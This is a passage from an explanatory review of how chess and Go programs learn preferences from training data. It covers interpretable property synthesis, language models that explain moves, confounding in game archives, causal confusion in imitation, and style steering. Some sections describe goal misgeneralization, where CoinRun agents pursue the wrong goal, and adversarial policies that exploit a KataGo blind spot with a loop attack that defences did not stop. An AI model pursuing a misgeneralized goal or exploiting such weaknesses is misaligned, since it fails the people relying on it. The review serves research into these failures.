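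They also don't show that every part of BinProp is necessary. When Press and Golubev chose at random among the properties that fitted the example boards, four models scored about as high as with the ranking. One reason may be that the ranking favours very general properties. A material lead with a Δ of 0.56 and a fit of only 50 per cent ranks above a positional property with a Δ of 0.12 and a perfect fit. Checking the fit mattered far more than the ranking. When the program ranked by Δ alone, the score of one model, Qwen3.5, fell from 17.8 to 1.6 per cent. In shorter runs of the search, independent proposals without feedback did better than the full method for three of the four strongest models, though each condition was run only once.

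A high score doesn't make a property easy to understand, either. Of Fable 5's 20 properties, 19 combine several ideas. One of them is true if the player can do any of several things, such as win material by a capture, attack a weak pawn, safely advance a passed pawn or attack the enemy king, and if further conditions about material and safety also hold. Such a property can be true for different reasons on different boards. Most of Opus 5's properties contain a single idea, and Opus 5 scored almost as well.

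Press and Golubev also compared BinProp with commentary based on probes. An existing method ranks 21 concepts that probes detect in Leela's network and gives the top five to a language model. With Fable 5 as the language model, this method scored 5.1 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to commentary because BinProp's properties are already programs, whereas the test has to turn each commentary text into programs and gives it zero unless at least one of them works and passes two accuracy checks.

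In Go and shogi, BinProp again raised the scores of all eight models. In draughts it raised seven of the eight, but the score of Fable 5, which had gained a lot in chess, fell from 35.5 to 24.1 per cent.

The method also found three properties that boards have eight single moves after AlphaGo's Move 37, but not after the three alternatives that KataGo ranked highest. These properties concern the move's merit, not AlphaGo's reasons for playing it. Press and Golubev acknowledge that their score has this limit in general.

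### What titled players preferred

A program can pass a test on unseen boards without helping a player, so Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to compare explanations. The group included nine FIDE Masters, three International Masters and three players with lower titles. For each question, they saw two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one from direct prompting and one from BinProp. They chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better for White or Black, without knowing the methods or scores.

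The players preferred BinProp in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent. The interval includes 50 per cent, so players may have no preference. They chose the explanation with the higher generalization score in 60.8 per cent of cases, and that interval also just includes 50 per cent. The intervals are wide because answers from the same player, or to the same question, aren't independent.

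Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63 per cent of the time. On questions with at least 75 per cent agreement, the players chose the higher-scoring explanation in 68.4 per cent of cases, with an interval from 51.4 to 84.0 per cent. This is the best evidence that the score is related to what players value, but it uses only 133 of the 232 choices, and the players' own answers determined which choices were included.

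A preference is also weaker evidence than an improvement in play, because a player may prefer an explanation for sounding like ordinary chess commentary even if it wouldn't help them choose a move. The grandmaster study had a better outcome measure, since its participants had to find moves in new positions. But unlike the preference study, it didn't compare alternative explanations for the same position.

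Press and Golubev also tested the link to chess strength without players. They repeatedly picked ten properties at random from the lists of the four best models and used their weighted sum to evaluate positions. Sets with higher average generalization scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better, with a correlation of 0.66. Properties that generalize therefore tend to contain useful chess knowledge, though it's unclear how much of it a player can absorb.

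### Rules that suggest a move

*Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) uses rules that both describe a position and suggest what to play, whereas BinProp's properties only describe the position. Each rule, called a tactic, consists of logical conditions and the moves it suggests when a position meets them. The rule for a fork, for example, checks whether a piece can move to a square from which it attacks the enemy king and another piece. If so, it suggests that move. Krishnan and Martens call the work preliminary, and it appeared as a preprint only in October 2026.

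The seven rules come from PAL, a 1992 system that learned patterns from examples by inductive logic programming. This technique searches for a rule that covers all the positive examples of a pattern and none of the negative ones. PAL generated new examples by altering old ones, and a person labelled them. Krishnan and Martens adapted the rules to suggest moves and rewrote them by hand as programs, so the synthesis is only partly automatic.

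They checked the rules on 325,830 positions from 5,000 Lichess games. Coverage is the share of positions that a rule matches. Divergence measures how much worse its suggestions are than an engine's best moves:

divergence = average of Σ error(mᵢ) / log₂(1 + i)

The sum is over the moves a rule suggests, at most three. A move's error is the difference between the engine's evaluation of that move and its evaluation of the move it would choose itself. The average is over the positions the rule matches, and lower values are better.

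| Rule | Coverage | Divergence from Stockfish 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 96% | 379 |
| Give check | 45% | 549 |
| Fork the king and another piece | 32% | 676 |
| Skewer (a check that exposes a piece behind the king) | 22% | 748 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 |

All seven rules did worse than a random move when evaluated with Stockfish. When Krishnan and Martens evaluated them with a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100, five of the seven did better than random. They conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play.

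However, the comparison with random moves may make the rules look worse than they are. The sum gives weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5 to a rule's three suggestions. If the random baseline suggests only one move, as its description implies, a rule whose three suggestions are each as good as a random move would have a divergence of about 700. Some of the rules may then be better than random. The engines also looked only one move ahead, which makes their evaluations of tactics unreliable.

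Even so, transparency alone isn't enough to make a good explanation. Krishnan and Martens's rules are completely transparent, but "give a fork if you can" would explain a superhuman program's moves poorly because it omits the conditions under which a fork is good. The researchers propose a more direct test, in which Maia plays a rule's suggestion whenever a rule matches and they measure whether it wins more games. They had not yet run this test, and they did not test the rules on people.

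### Language models that play and explain

Most players prefer explanations in words. Two projects from 2026 trained small language models to choose a move and explain it, and both used a strong chess engine to supply the chess knowledge that ordinary language models lack.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents C1, a language model with 4 billion parameters that started with almost no ability to solve chess puzzles. Stockfish first computed the best line for each of about 39,000 training puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote an explanation of 4 to 10 sentences for each puzzle. It was instructed to reason as if it didn't know the solution while steering towards Stockfish's line. C1 learned to reproduce these explanations without seeing the hints Gemini had received. It then trained on new puzzles, receiving a reward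 only when its final move matched Stockfish's.

C1 found the right first move in 48.1 per cent of 900 test puzzles, compared with 40.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash without Stockfish's help. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 puzzles, training with the pretence of not knowing the answer raised accuracy from 16.3 to 20.1 per cent.

These figures measure only the accuracy of the first move. Tang and colleagues treat this as a proxy for the quality of the reasoning, but a model can find the right move and give a bad reason for it. Their own results give reason for doubt, because the reward stage raised accuracy from 51 to 65 per cent on the easiest puzzles but lowered it from 26 to 22 per cent on the hardest. The team suggests that the written reasoning may not capture the real logic of hard puzzles. That is plausible, since Gemini wrote the reasoning to fit an answer it already had. With only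 100 puzzles at each level, though, the drop could also be chance.

Queen, by Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, takes information directly from Leela's activations instead of from Stockfish's lines. It connects a Leela network to a language model of 3 billion parameters, so that the language model can draw on the activations for all 64 squares while it writes. Training had three stages:

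1. The connection learned to answer questions that a program could check, first about the pieces on the board and later about checks and captures up to eight moves ahead. The two networks themselves stayed fixed.
2. The model learned the format of an explanation from GPT-5.6 Sol's answers for 15,000 positions.
3. The model improved its own explanations by looking ahead.

In the third stage, the model proposes three moves for a position and explains each resulting position. Another language model combines the three explanations into one for the original position, including why the alternatives are worse. Stockfish filters out combined explanations whose line is worse than the original line, and the model learns from the rest. Each round therefore teaches the model to write directly what it previously had to work out from later positions, much as AlphaZero's policy learns to predict the results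 of its search.

After seven rounds, the model's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in blitz. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. C1 lost all 32 of its games despite having solved nearly half of a set of puzzles. The estimates are rough because each model played only 32 games.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the lines in the explanations as well as playing strength. A line passes if Stockfish's evaluation shows no move lowering the expected winning rate by 10 percentage points or more. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, 68.8 per cent of Queen's lines passed, compared with 66.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 65.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences are small for a sample of this size. Queen's lead was clearer on the first move alone, where it avoided a mistake in 91.6 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 82.5 per cent for Gemini.

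For the prose, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to give scores from 1 to 5:

| Model | Choice of lines to discuss | Correct use of chess concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| C1 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

Queen's weakest result is on whether its explanations use ideas such as forks and pins correctly and don't invent any, which matters most to a learner. Bhaskar and colleagues note that false claims can survive when the model combines explanations and trains on them. Stockfish's filter can't remove these claims because it checks only the moves. The scores also need some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the examples that started Queen's training and is both the judge and one of the models compared. It gave its own explanations the highest marks for concepts and fluency. No players judged the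 explanations in this comparison.

The team tested whether Queen simply reads off Leela's preferred move and invents a reason for it, using 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost equally good. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 per cent of them, so it doesn't just copy Leela's policy. But this also means its text can't be a reliable explanation of Leela's choices, even though it draws on Leela's activations.

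The disagreement also doesn't show that the text explains Queen's own choice. In the published example, the best move appears in the second sentence, before the analysis. A language model writes from left to right, so the analysis can't have influenced the choice of move. A direct test would be to have the model write its analysis before naming a move, then edit a claim in the analysis and see whether the move changes.

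## Causes and correlates of winning in the training games

A network gets its preferences from its training games, which show which moves came before a win but not which of them caused it. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, gives the best-known example in *Deep Thinking* (2017). By his account, the computer scientist Donald Michie and a few colleagues trained a program on positions from grandmaster games in the early 1980s. The program seemed to judge positions well, but in an actual game it soon gave away its queen for very little. Grandmasters rarely give up a queen unless the sacrifice wins, so the program had apparently learned that giving up the queen leads to victory.

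This is an anecdote, with no games or measurements to check the explanation against. A similar story, in which the army trains a network to spot tanks in photographs but it learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, turned out to be unfounded. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back decades, none of which leads to an original experiment. They differ on whether the network relied on the weather, the time of day or the film processing. The most likely origin is a question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

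NeuroChess, a chess program from the 1990s, learned to evaluate positions largely from grandmaster games. Grandmasters win more often after moving the queen to the centre, but they move it there only when the opponent can't harass it. NeuroChess didn't learn that condition, so it brought its queen to the centre as early as it could, even when the queen could be harassed there.

### A move's win rate is not its effect

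Suppose that players can choose between moves X and Y in a certain position, and that an archive contains 1,000 games with each. In this invented example there are no draws:

| | Wins with X | Wins with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strong players | 70% of 900 games | 72% of 300 games |
| Weak players | 40% of 100 games | 45% of 700 games |
| All players | 67.0% | 53.1% |
| Adjusted for skill | 58.0% | 61.2% |

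Move Y is better than move X for both strong and weak players, but X has the higher overall win rate because 90 per cent of the players who choose it are strong. Skill is a confounder because it influences both the choice of move and the result.

The overall win rate is

P(win | move) = Σ P(win | move, s) × P(s | move)

where the sum runs over the skill levels s. The last factor is the share of each skill level among the players who chose the move. To estimate the move's effect, we replace it with the share among all players:

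P(win | do(move)) = Σ P(win | move, s) × P(s)

Here do(move) means that someone makes the players choose the move, whatever they would have preferred. Of the 2,000 players, 60 per cent are strong, so the adjusted win rate is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58.0 per cent for X and 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 45 = 61.2 per cent for Y. The players who chose X won 67.0 per cent of their games and, by the same calculation, could have expected to win 69.3 per cent with Y.

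The adjustment works only if s includes everything that influences both the choice and the result. If strong players also choose X mainly when their opponents are short of time, X will still look too good after adjusting for skill alone. Everything in s must also come before the move. Adjusting for material ten moves later, for example, would remove part of the effect we want to measure, because winning material may be how the move helps.

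A value network that doesn't receive the players' ratings can't make this adjustment directly. It minimizes its error by predicting the overall win rate, which on the scale from −1 to 1 is 0.34 after X and 0.06 after Y. A program that chose its move by these values would play X. The predictions would be accurate for games like those in the archive, so testing the network on other games from the archive wouldn't reveal the problem.

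In the queen story, whether the sacrifice works in the position matters more than the player's rating. A network could in principle learn to recognise this from the board. The formula, though, needs win rates for both sound and unsound sacrifices, and grandmaster games contain very few unsound ones. More grandmaster games would hardly help, but games between beginners, who often lose a queen for nothing, would supply the missing cases.

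### Estimating a move's value from the players' skill

Splitting players into skill groups requires every group to have enough games with each move. *Removing Skill Bias from Gaming Statistics* (Yang, 2018) proposes a correction that needs only the results for one move and reliable estimates of the players' skill.

He models a two-player game as a series of small contests. Winning a particular contest, which stands for making a certain move, adds an amount c to a player's chance of winning the game. Better players tend to win more of the contests, so

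P(win | move) = 0.5 + c + B

where B is the advantage that the players who make the move have in all the other contests. A good move thus gets credit for the other good moves of the people who play it. A bad move can have a win rate above 50 per cent if B is large enough.

To remove B, Yang compares the players who made the move with those who didn't:

c = (P_cond − P_skill) / (1 − 8ε²)

P_cond is the win rate with the move. P_skill is the chance that a random player from the first group beats a random player from the second, with players weighted by how often they appear in the games. Subtracting P_skill removes slightly too much, because the first group is better partly because it makes this move. The denominator corrects for this using ε, the extra probability that a player one standard deviation above average makes the move.

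In Yang's small example, three players play 100 games, and the side that makes the move in question wins 60 per cent of them. Judging by the players' results against each other, that side should win 64 per cent. The numerator is 0.60 − 0.64 = −0.04, and the full formula gives about −0.05. The raw win rate suggests that the move raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but the formula estimates that the move lowers it by about 5.

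Yang also simulated players who learn from a "misguided expert". The game had 30 contests, each worth 1 percentage point, and the expert was wrong about only one. These players' win rates made that contest look much less valuable than it was and the others more valuable. The correction brought the estimates back close to 1 point.

For a real game, he used records of more than 30,000 online games of *Through the Ages*, a board game about building a civilisation. Good players chose a card called Pyramids especially often, but its win rate was only about 50 per cent. Its corrected value was negative, because the better-than-average players who chose it should have won more often. Library of Alexandria had a positive corrected value, although good players chose it no more often than weak ones.

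The values for one group of cards stayed much the same when Yang used only the games with stronger players. That is encouraging, because the model treats each contest as independent, while the cards in this game depend heavily on one another. But it doesn't confirm that Pyramids is a bad card, because both estimates would be too low if players tend to choose it when better cards have gone or when they are already behind. The formula also assumes that no single move changes the result much and that win rates are near 50 per cent, so it suits subtle preferences better than decisive moves such as queen sacrifices.

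### Copying an expert from the wrong clue

A network that learns by copying an expert's moves can make a mistake similar to the one in the archive example, even if it never sees any results. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on video that includes the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, since a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, and because the light is off, the network doesn't brake.

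The team reproduced this in several control tasks, including the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Two networks with the same design learned from the same demonstrations, but one received the ordinary screen and the other received the screen with a symbol for the expert's previous action. Both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new demonstrations. But the network with the extra symbol needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

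de Haan and colleagues cite similar results from another group's simulated driving experiment. The two networks there differed in whether they saw the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Average interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Average collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

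The collision figures vary so much that the last difference is uncertain, but the distances support the same conclusion. The Atari results are more convincing because the researchers added the symbol themselves and so knew it was irrelevant. In the driving experiment, past positions also carry useful information, and the network may have used them badly for some other reason.

Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs the network should use. If the input has n factors, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes for the expert's actions. The team trains one network to handle all of these sets by hiding random factors each time and telling the network which ones are hidden. The network then plays with different factors hidden. A linear regression estimates how much each visible factor adds to the score, and later trials favour the sets with the highest predicted scores. If seeing the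 brake light lowers the score, the procedure learns to hide it. If an expert is available, the team can instead ask what the expert would do in the situations where the network's choices vary most with which factors are hidden.

A chess network that sees the previous moves can use similar clues. A strong opponent who has just left a piece undefended usually has a reason, so the opportunity to capture it is evidence against doing so. A network that relied on this in master games would miss free pieces against a beginner. None of these studies tested chess networks for this habit.

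### When the learner sees less than the player

In the brake-light experiments, the learner sees too much. Li and colleagues studied the opposite case in Pong, where a skilled agent sees the whole screen and a learner watches its games with the opponent hidden. The skilled agent shoots towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return the ball. The learner sees that centre shots nearly always win, but can't see that they win because the opponent is stuck.

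The team trained two kinds of standard learner on these games using deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. Neither learned to play well. A third learner, which practised in the masked game without demonstrations, also failed. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the masking, although the demonstrations made learning worse.

Their method, Causal DQN, assumes the worst wherever the records can't give an answer. For a single decision it reduces to

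lower bound = P(x) × R(x) + (1 − P(x)) × a

Here P(x) is how often the skilled agent chose action x in what looks to the learner like the same situation, R(x) is the average reward when it did so, and a is the lowest possible reward. For the second part, the full version also uses the worst possible next situation.

In an invented example with rewards from 0 to 1, the skilled agent shoots to the centre 20 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.9, and to the side 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.6.

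| Shot | Average in the records | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Side | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

A standard learner would always shoot to the centre. The cautious learner chooses the side, because even in the worst case that shot is worth 0.48. We can't tell from the records which shot is better, because the two ranges overlap.

Li and colleagues report that, on twelve Atari games, Causal DQN consistently beat the standard method wherever the learner's view differed from the skilled agent's and hidden confounders were present. However, the method favours whatever the skilled agent does often. In chess, it would avoid rare sacrifices whether or not they were sound, because the lower bound for an action that players seldom choose is always close to the worst reward.

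### One result shared by a whole game

AlphaGo's first value network used a different kind of clue to predict the winner. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training the network on complete games between people. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so a network can learn to recognise the game from stones that stay on the board and recall who won. This lowers the training error without teaching the network anything about new games.

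For the next version, the team generated 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. For each game, the program drew a random move number U. A policy trained to imitate people played the first U − 1 moves, and the program then picked one legal move completely at random. A stronger policy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the rest of the game for both sides. Only the position after the random move went into the training set, with the final result as its label.

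| Training data | Squared error in training | Squared error on test positions |
|---|---|---|
| All positions of human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position per self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The gap between training and test error almost disappeared, as expected if memorisation had been the problem. The fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the team also replaced human games with self-play games, whose results may be easier to predict.

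The random move also makes these games less confounded than an archive, because it carries no information about the strength or intentions of the player who made it. The same policy then played both sides, which removes differences in skill from the result and leaves the effect of the position when this policy plays it out.

### Agents that run to where the coin used to be

A program that chooses its own actions and receives the true reward can still learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, often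 passing the coin without collecting it.

In another of their games, the agent opens chests with keys and is rewarded only for opening chests. It trained on levels with more chests than keys, where collecting every key is sensible. On levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could no longer use. A chess program could likewise seek attacking chances even when they don't help it win, if it mostly trained on positions where attacking was the way to win.

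The CoinRun agent tried millions of actions and saw what each one led to, so it wasn't misled by another player's choices. But none of its actions could move the coin. In every training level, going to the coin earned the same reward as going to the right end, so the agent couldn't learn from experience which of the two mattered.

### How far self-play solves the problem

Early self-play in an AlphaZero-type program works much like a randomised experiment, because the program draws its moves at random in proportion to how often its search visited them. The probabilities depend only on the position and the current network, so no player's hidden knowledge affects the choice. If the same position arose often enough, the win rates of its moves would show how each one really affects this program's chances of winning. Both sides also use the same network, so a strong player can't make a weak move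 look good by choosing it against weaker opponents.

Yang is less optimistic because he argues that a program changes during training, so its games resemble those of a group of players with different skills. He uses AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as evidence. The two programs had the same network architecture, but Master's training began with human games. Because Zero became clearly stronger, Yang infers that Master had inherited human misconceptions that self-play didn't remove. However, Master also used hand-made input features and fast simulated games, and Zero used neither, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the human games. Yang's argument applies better to training in which different versions play each other than to AlphaZero's games against its current self.

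In self-play, however, a sound sacrifice will lose if the program doesn't yet know how to continue the attack, and training will then make the program less likely to sacrifice again in such positions. The program may need to learn the continuation first, but it rarely makes the sacrifice, so it gets little practice at continuing the attack.

Positions also hardly ever repeat, so the network has to generalise from similar ones, and correlated features become a problem again. Suppose the program pushes its h-pawn to h6 only when its own king is safe. The network could then give a higher evaluation for the pawn on h6, the safe king or both, and it would predict the results of the program's games equally well in all three cases. Random choices between moves don't separate the two features if the program almost never reaches positions with only one of them.

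Playing many training games doesn't guarantee that a program will encounter a particular position. If a position requires five consecutive moves to which the program assigns a probability of 1 per cent each, it arises about once in 10 billion games, over 200 times as many as AlphaZero played in its chess training. Noise in the search makes unusual moves somewhat more common, but five in a row are still extremely rare. An opponent who wants that position can deliberately play towards it.

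### Opponents who find the unvisited positions

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program only in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, so the adversary learned to beat KataGo rather than to play good Go in general. It was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

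In the most successful attack, the adversary starts a small group inside KataGo's area, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed loop of stones. The adversary then slowly encloses the loop from the outside. KataGo could still save the loop, but it keeps predicting a win until shortly before the adversary captures all of it. Human players have learned to carry out this attack without a computer. The adversary could also beat other Go programs, though much less often.

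Self-play may explain the mistake. When KataGo plays itself, both sides treat the loop as safe, so neither attacks it and the mistake doesn't affect the result. The value network can then learn to rate such loops as safe, which they are in nearly all of its training games. The experiments show that KataGo misjudges these positions, but not which feature of a loop causes the error. The network's design could also contribute, because the network mainly combines information from neighbouring points and a loop can stretch across much of the board.

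In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each:

| Defence | Wins for the new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on hand-made positions with such loops | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but the new adversaries still won, mostly with other versions of the loop. The transformer can relate distant points directly, so its failure is evidence that KataGo's usual type of network is not the only cause. The self-play data is still a strong candidate, but all three programs also used the same kind of search and learned from the same kind of reward.

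The second defence comes closest to fixing the training data, because each round adds games against an opponent that exploits the program's current weakness. The program learns about the attacks in those games, but apparently does not learn a general rule for when a loop is in danger. A high score against old attacks is therefore poor evidence that the weakness is gone, and it is better to test the program by letting a new opponent search for the weakness.

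### Changing the data and training again

We can test whether X is a better move than Y without training anything. We start games from the positions after X and after Y, and assign players to them at random. If the win rates are 58.0 and 61.2 per cent, we need about 3,700 games with each move to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

To find out what causes a program's preference, we have to change the suspected feature of its training data, retrain it in the same way, and see whether the preference changes. Langosco and colleagues did this for CoinRun by putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels. The retrained agents missed the coin less often when it was moved. Since the game, the reward and the training method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the coin's fixed position had caused the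 original agents to miss it. The Atari experiments with the previous-action symbol provide equally strong evidence of causation.

It is harder to change only one thing in chess games, because removing one concept, as Pálsson and Björnsson did, also removes whatever accompanies it. To test the explanation for why a network gives its queen away, one could train one network on grandmaster games and a second on the same games plus positions in which someone has given up a queen for nothing. A third network, trained on the grandmaster games plus the same number of extra positions without a lost queen, would control for the effect of additional data. If only the second network stopped giving its queen away, the likely cause of the mistake would be the lack of failed queen sacrifices in the grandmaster games.

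The test would need several networks of each kind, because a habit can depend on the random starting parameters, as AlphaZero's reply in the Ruy Lopez did. If a habit appears in half of all runs by chance, a single pair of runs will differ in the predicted direction a quarter of the time even when the data change has no effect. With five runs of each kind, the chance that all five original networks and none of the changed ones have the habit is about 1 in 1,000.

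No one has yet run this experiment on the preference for safe moves in the last layers of Leela's network. The steering experiments couldn't show which training games produced that preference. Leela might have learned caution because most sacrifices in its self-play games failed, or because it was too weak at the time to follow them up. To help separate these explanations, researchers could train one set of networks with extra games that start just after a sound sacrifice, and another with the same number of extra games from quiet positions. If weak follow-up caused the caution, it should decrease once the program has learned to win the games that start after a sacrifice. Networks trained on games labelled as attacking need a similar control, since the label may select stronger players as well as bolder ones.

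## Setting style by the choice of games

A network trained on different games may play in a different style. To show this, researchers need to measure style, but players disagree about what to measure. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, surveyed 50 chess players, arbiters and other experts, many of them at an international university tournament in Bologna in September 2025, and 92 per cent said that playing style exists. The large majority isn't surprising, because the question defined style as a recurrent pattern of preferences in choosing moves, and the only other answer was that nothing matters except finding the best move.

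Most respondents also accepted four categories as valid and useful: positional or strategic (88 per cent), attacking or tactical (79), solid or defensive (75) and creative or unorthodox (71). They found the categories harder to apply. When Frisoni and colleagues asked them for the dominant style of ten leading grandmasters, they largely agreed on only four. They saw Anand, Nakamura and Vachier-Lagrave as attacking players and Caruana as a positional one. On average, 19 per cent said they couldn't assign a style.

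When asked what makes a player recognisable, 88 per cent of respondents chose a leaning towards aggressive or defensive play, and 68 per cent chose how a player handles risk. Only 36 per cent chose the player's decisions between equally good moves, although those decisions distinguish a style from a weakness. A measure of aggressiveness therefore needs to record both how often a player attacks and how much move quality the player gives up by attacking.

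### Recognising players and counting moves

Another test of style is whether a program can recognise players by their moves. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025), a system given 100 games by one of 47,864 Lichess players identified the player 94.4 per cent of the time.

Such accuracy doesn't require large differences between players. Suppose one player moves a pawn on 22 per cent of turns and another on 20 per cent. One game of 40 moves is too short to tell them apart. Over 100 such games, the expected totals are 880 and 800 pawn moves, with a typical random variation of about 25, so the total will usually identify the player.

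A program can also recognise people by their favourite openings, their strength or their typical mistakes. Omi and colleagues point out that accuracy in an earlier study fell when the researchers left out the opening moves. The players in such studies are mostly amateurs, who differ more than professionals do. In Frisoni and colleagues' survey, 80 per cent of respondents thought professionals were recognisable by their moves alone, but the methods the team tried couldn't reliably tell the ten grandmasters apart.

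Counting what happens on the board is more direct. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, counts early queen trades, pawn moves, queenside castling, checks and captures to test a network that follows written descriptions of a style. These counts are easy to understand, but they depend on the positions a player reaches and on the opponent. For example, a player whose opponents defend badly will give more checks without being more aggressive.

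Omi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same set of positions for every player, with a network that imitates the player choosing the moves. They then calculate how much each move changes Stockfish's hand-written scores for concepts such as king danger, much as Sandmann and colleagues did for the layers of Leela's network. This still doesn't show whether a player prefers attacking moves or fails to notice better ones. To find out, the researchers would also have to compare the value of the chosen move with the values of the alternatives.

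### An aggressive style that nobody asked for

Training data can produce a style even if nobody chose the data for that purpose. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations of the legal moves in positions from 10 million games. Without using search, the largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. Strong players judged its style aggressive, although it was trained only to predict the value of each move.

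One possible explanation is that the network's errors favour sacrifices. It plays the move with the highest predicted value, so it is more likely to play a move it overrates than one it underrates. Suppose its predictions are almost exact for quiet moves but typically off by 10 percentage points of winning chance, in either direction, for sacrifices. It will then rate a sacrifice that is really 5 points worse than the best quiet move as better about 31 per cent of the time. The network would seem bold because sacrifices are harder to evaluate. If so, a deep Stockfish analysis should rate many of its sacrifices as worse than the quiet alternatives. If the analysis instead shows that they are sound, the network may have learned which sacrifices are good.

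### Copying people

Networks that imitate people can lose individual players' styles by averaging over many players. According to Badanin, the best of these networks at predicting human moves is Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, which matches the move a person played 57.1 per cent of the time. People with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so even a perfect model of the average player would often be wrong about an individual.

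The averaging matters more when the network plays. Suppose that in a certain kind of position, 60 per cent of players choose a quiet move and 40 per cent attack. A network can learn these probabilities exactly, but if it always plays the most probable move, it will never attack in such positions, and so will be more cautious than the players it learned from. Sampling moves from these probabilities would restore the average rate of attacks, but the network would still switch between different players' habits from one move to the next.

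Omi and colleagues give each player a separate set of numbers, a style vector, within one shared network. The vector controls small changes to some of the network's weights:

h = (W₀ + A Bᵀ) x

A = Σ αᵢ Aᵢ and B = Σ αᵢ Bᵢ

x is the input to one step of the network and h is its output. W₀ is the original weight matrix, which stays fixed. A and B are narrow matrices, so together they need far fewer parameters than W₀. All players share the same 32 pairs Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and each player's style vector contains the weights αᵢ, which set how much of each pair to use. The team divides the matrices into eight parts and mixes each part separately, so a style vector has 32 × 8 = 256 numbers. For a new player, the system has to learn only these numbers, and 100 games are enough.

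The base network predicted 54.4 per cent of moves correctly, and adding style vectors raised the average to 59.0 per cent. Some of the gain may come from the 5 million parameters that the shared matrices add. Giving every player someone else's vector would show how much of the gain depends on individual habits.

Omi and colleagues trained a new vector on the combined games of two players, and it was close to the average of the two players' own vectors. When they moved gradually from a weak player's vector to a strong player's, the win rate against the strong player rose roughly linearly. This is useful for building practice partners of any level, but it also means that the vectors encode strength as well as style.

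### Shifting one trait

To increase a trait such as king danger, Omi and colleagues select players who score more than two standard deviations above average on it. They then calculate

Δ = (average style vector of the selected players) − (average style vector of all players)

and add Δ to another player's vector. They did this for king danger and, separately, for use of the bishop pair, with 2,000 randomly chosen players. In both cases the intended trait increased and the other measured traits changed only modestly.

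The calculation does not hold other traits constant, however. Averaging removes differences unrelated to king danger, but any trait that usually accompanies king danger stays in Δ. Suppose a player's vector had only two numbers, one for attacking the king and one for strength, and the selected players averaged (0.9, 0.3) while all players averaged (0.5, 0.5). Δ would then be (0.4, −0.2), and adding it would make a player more aggressive but also weaker. If the comparison group consisted of players as strong as the selected ones, with an average of (0.5, 0.3), Δ would be (0.4, 0).

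This is the same confounding that makes a move's win rate misleading. Omi and colleagues don't report how the steered players' strength changed, so it is unclear whether the extra king danger comes from good attacks. It is also unclear from their description whose king is in danger, and a player can raise a general measure of king danger by exposing their own king.

### Copying grandmasters

Copying a top player's style is harder, because there are fewer games and the players differ less. Frisoni and colleagues started from a small language model that takes a chess game as text and predicts the next move. They made ten copies and trained each on the moves of one grandmaster, using between about 1,200 and 11,000 games per player.

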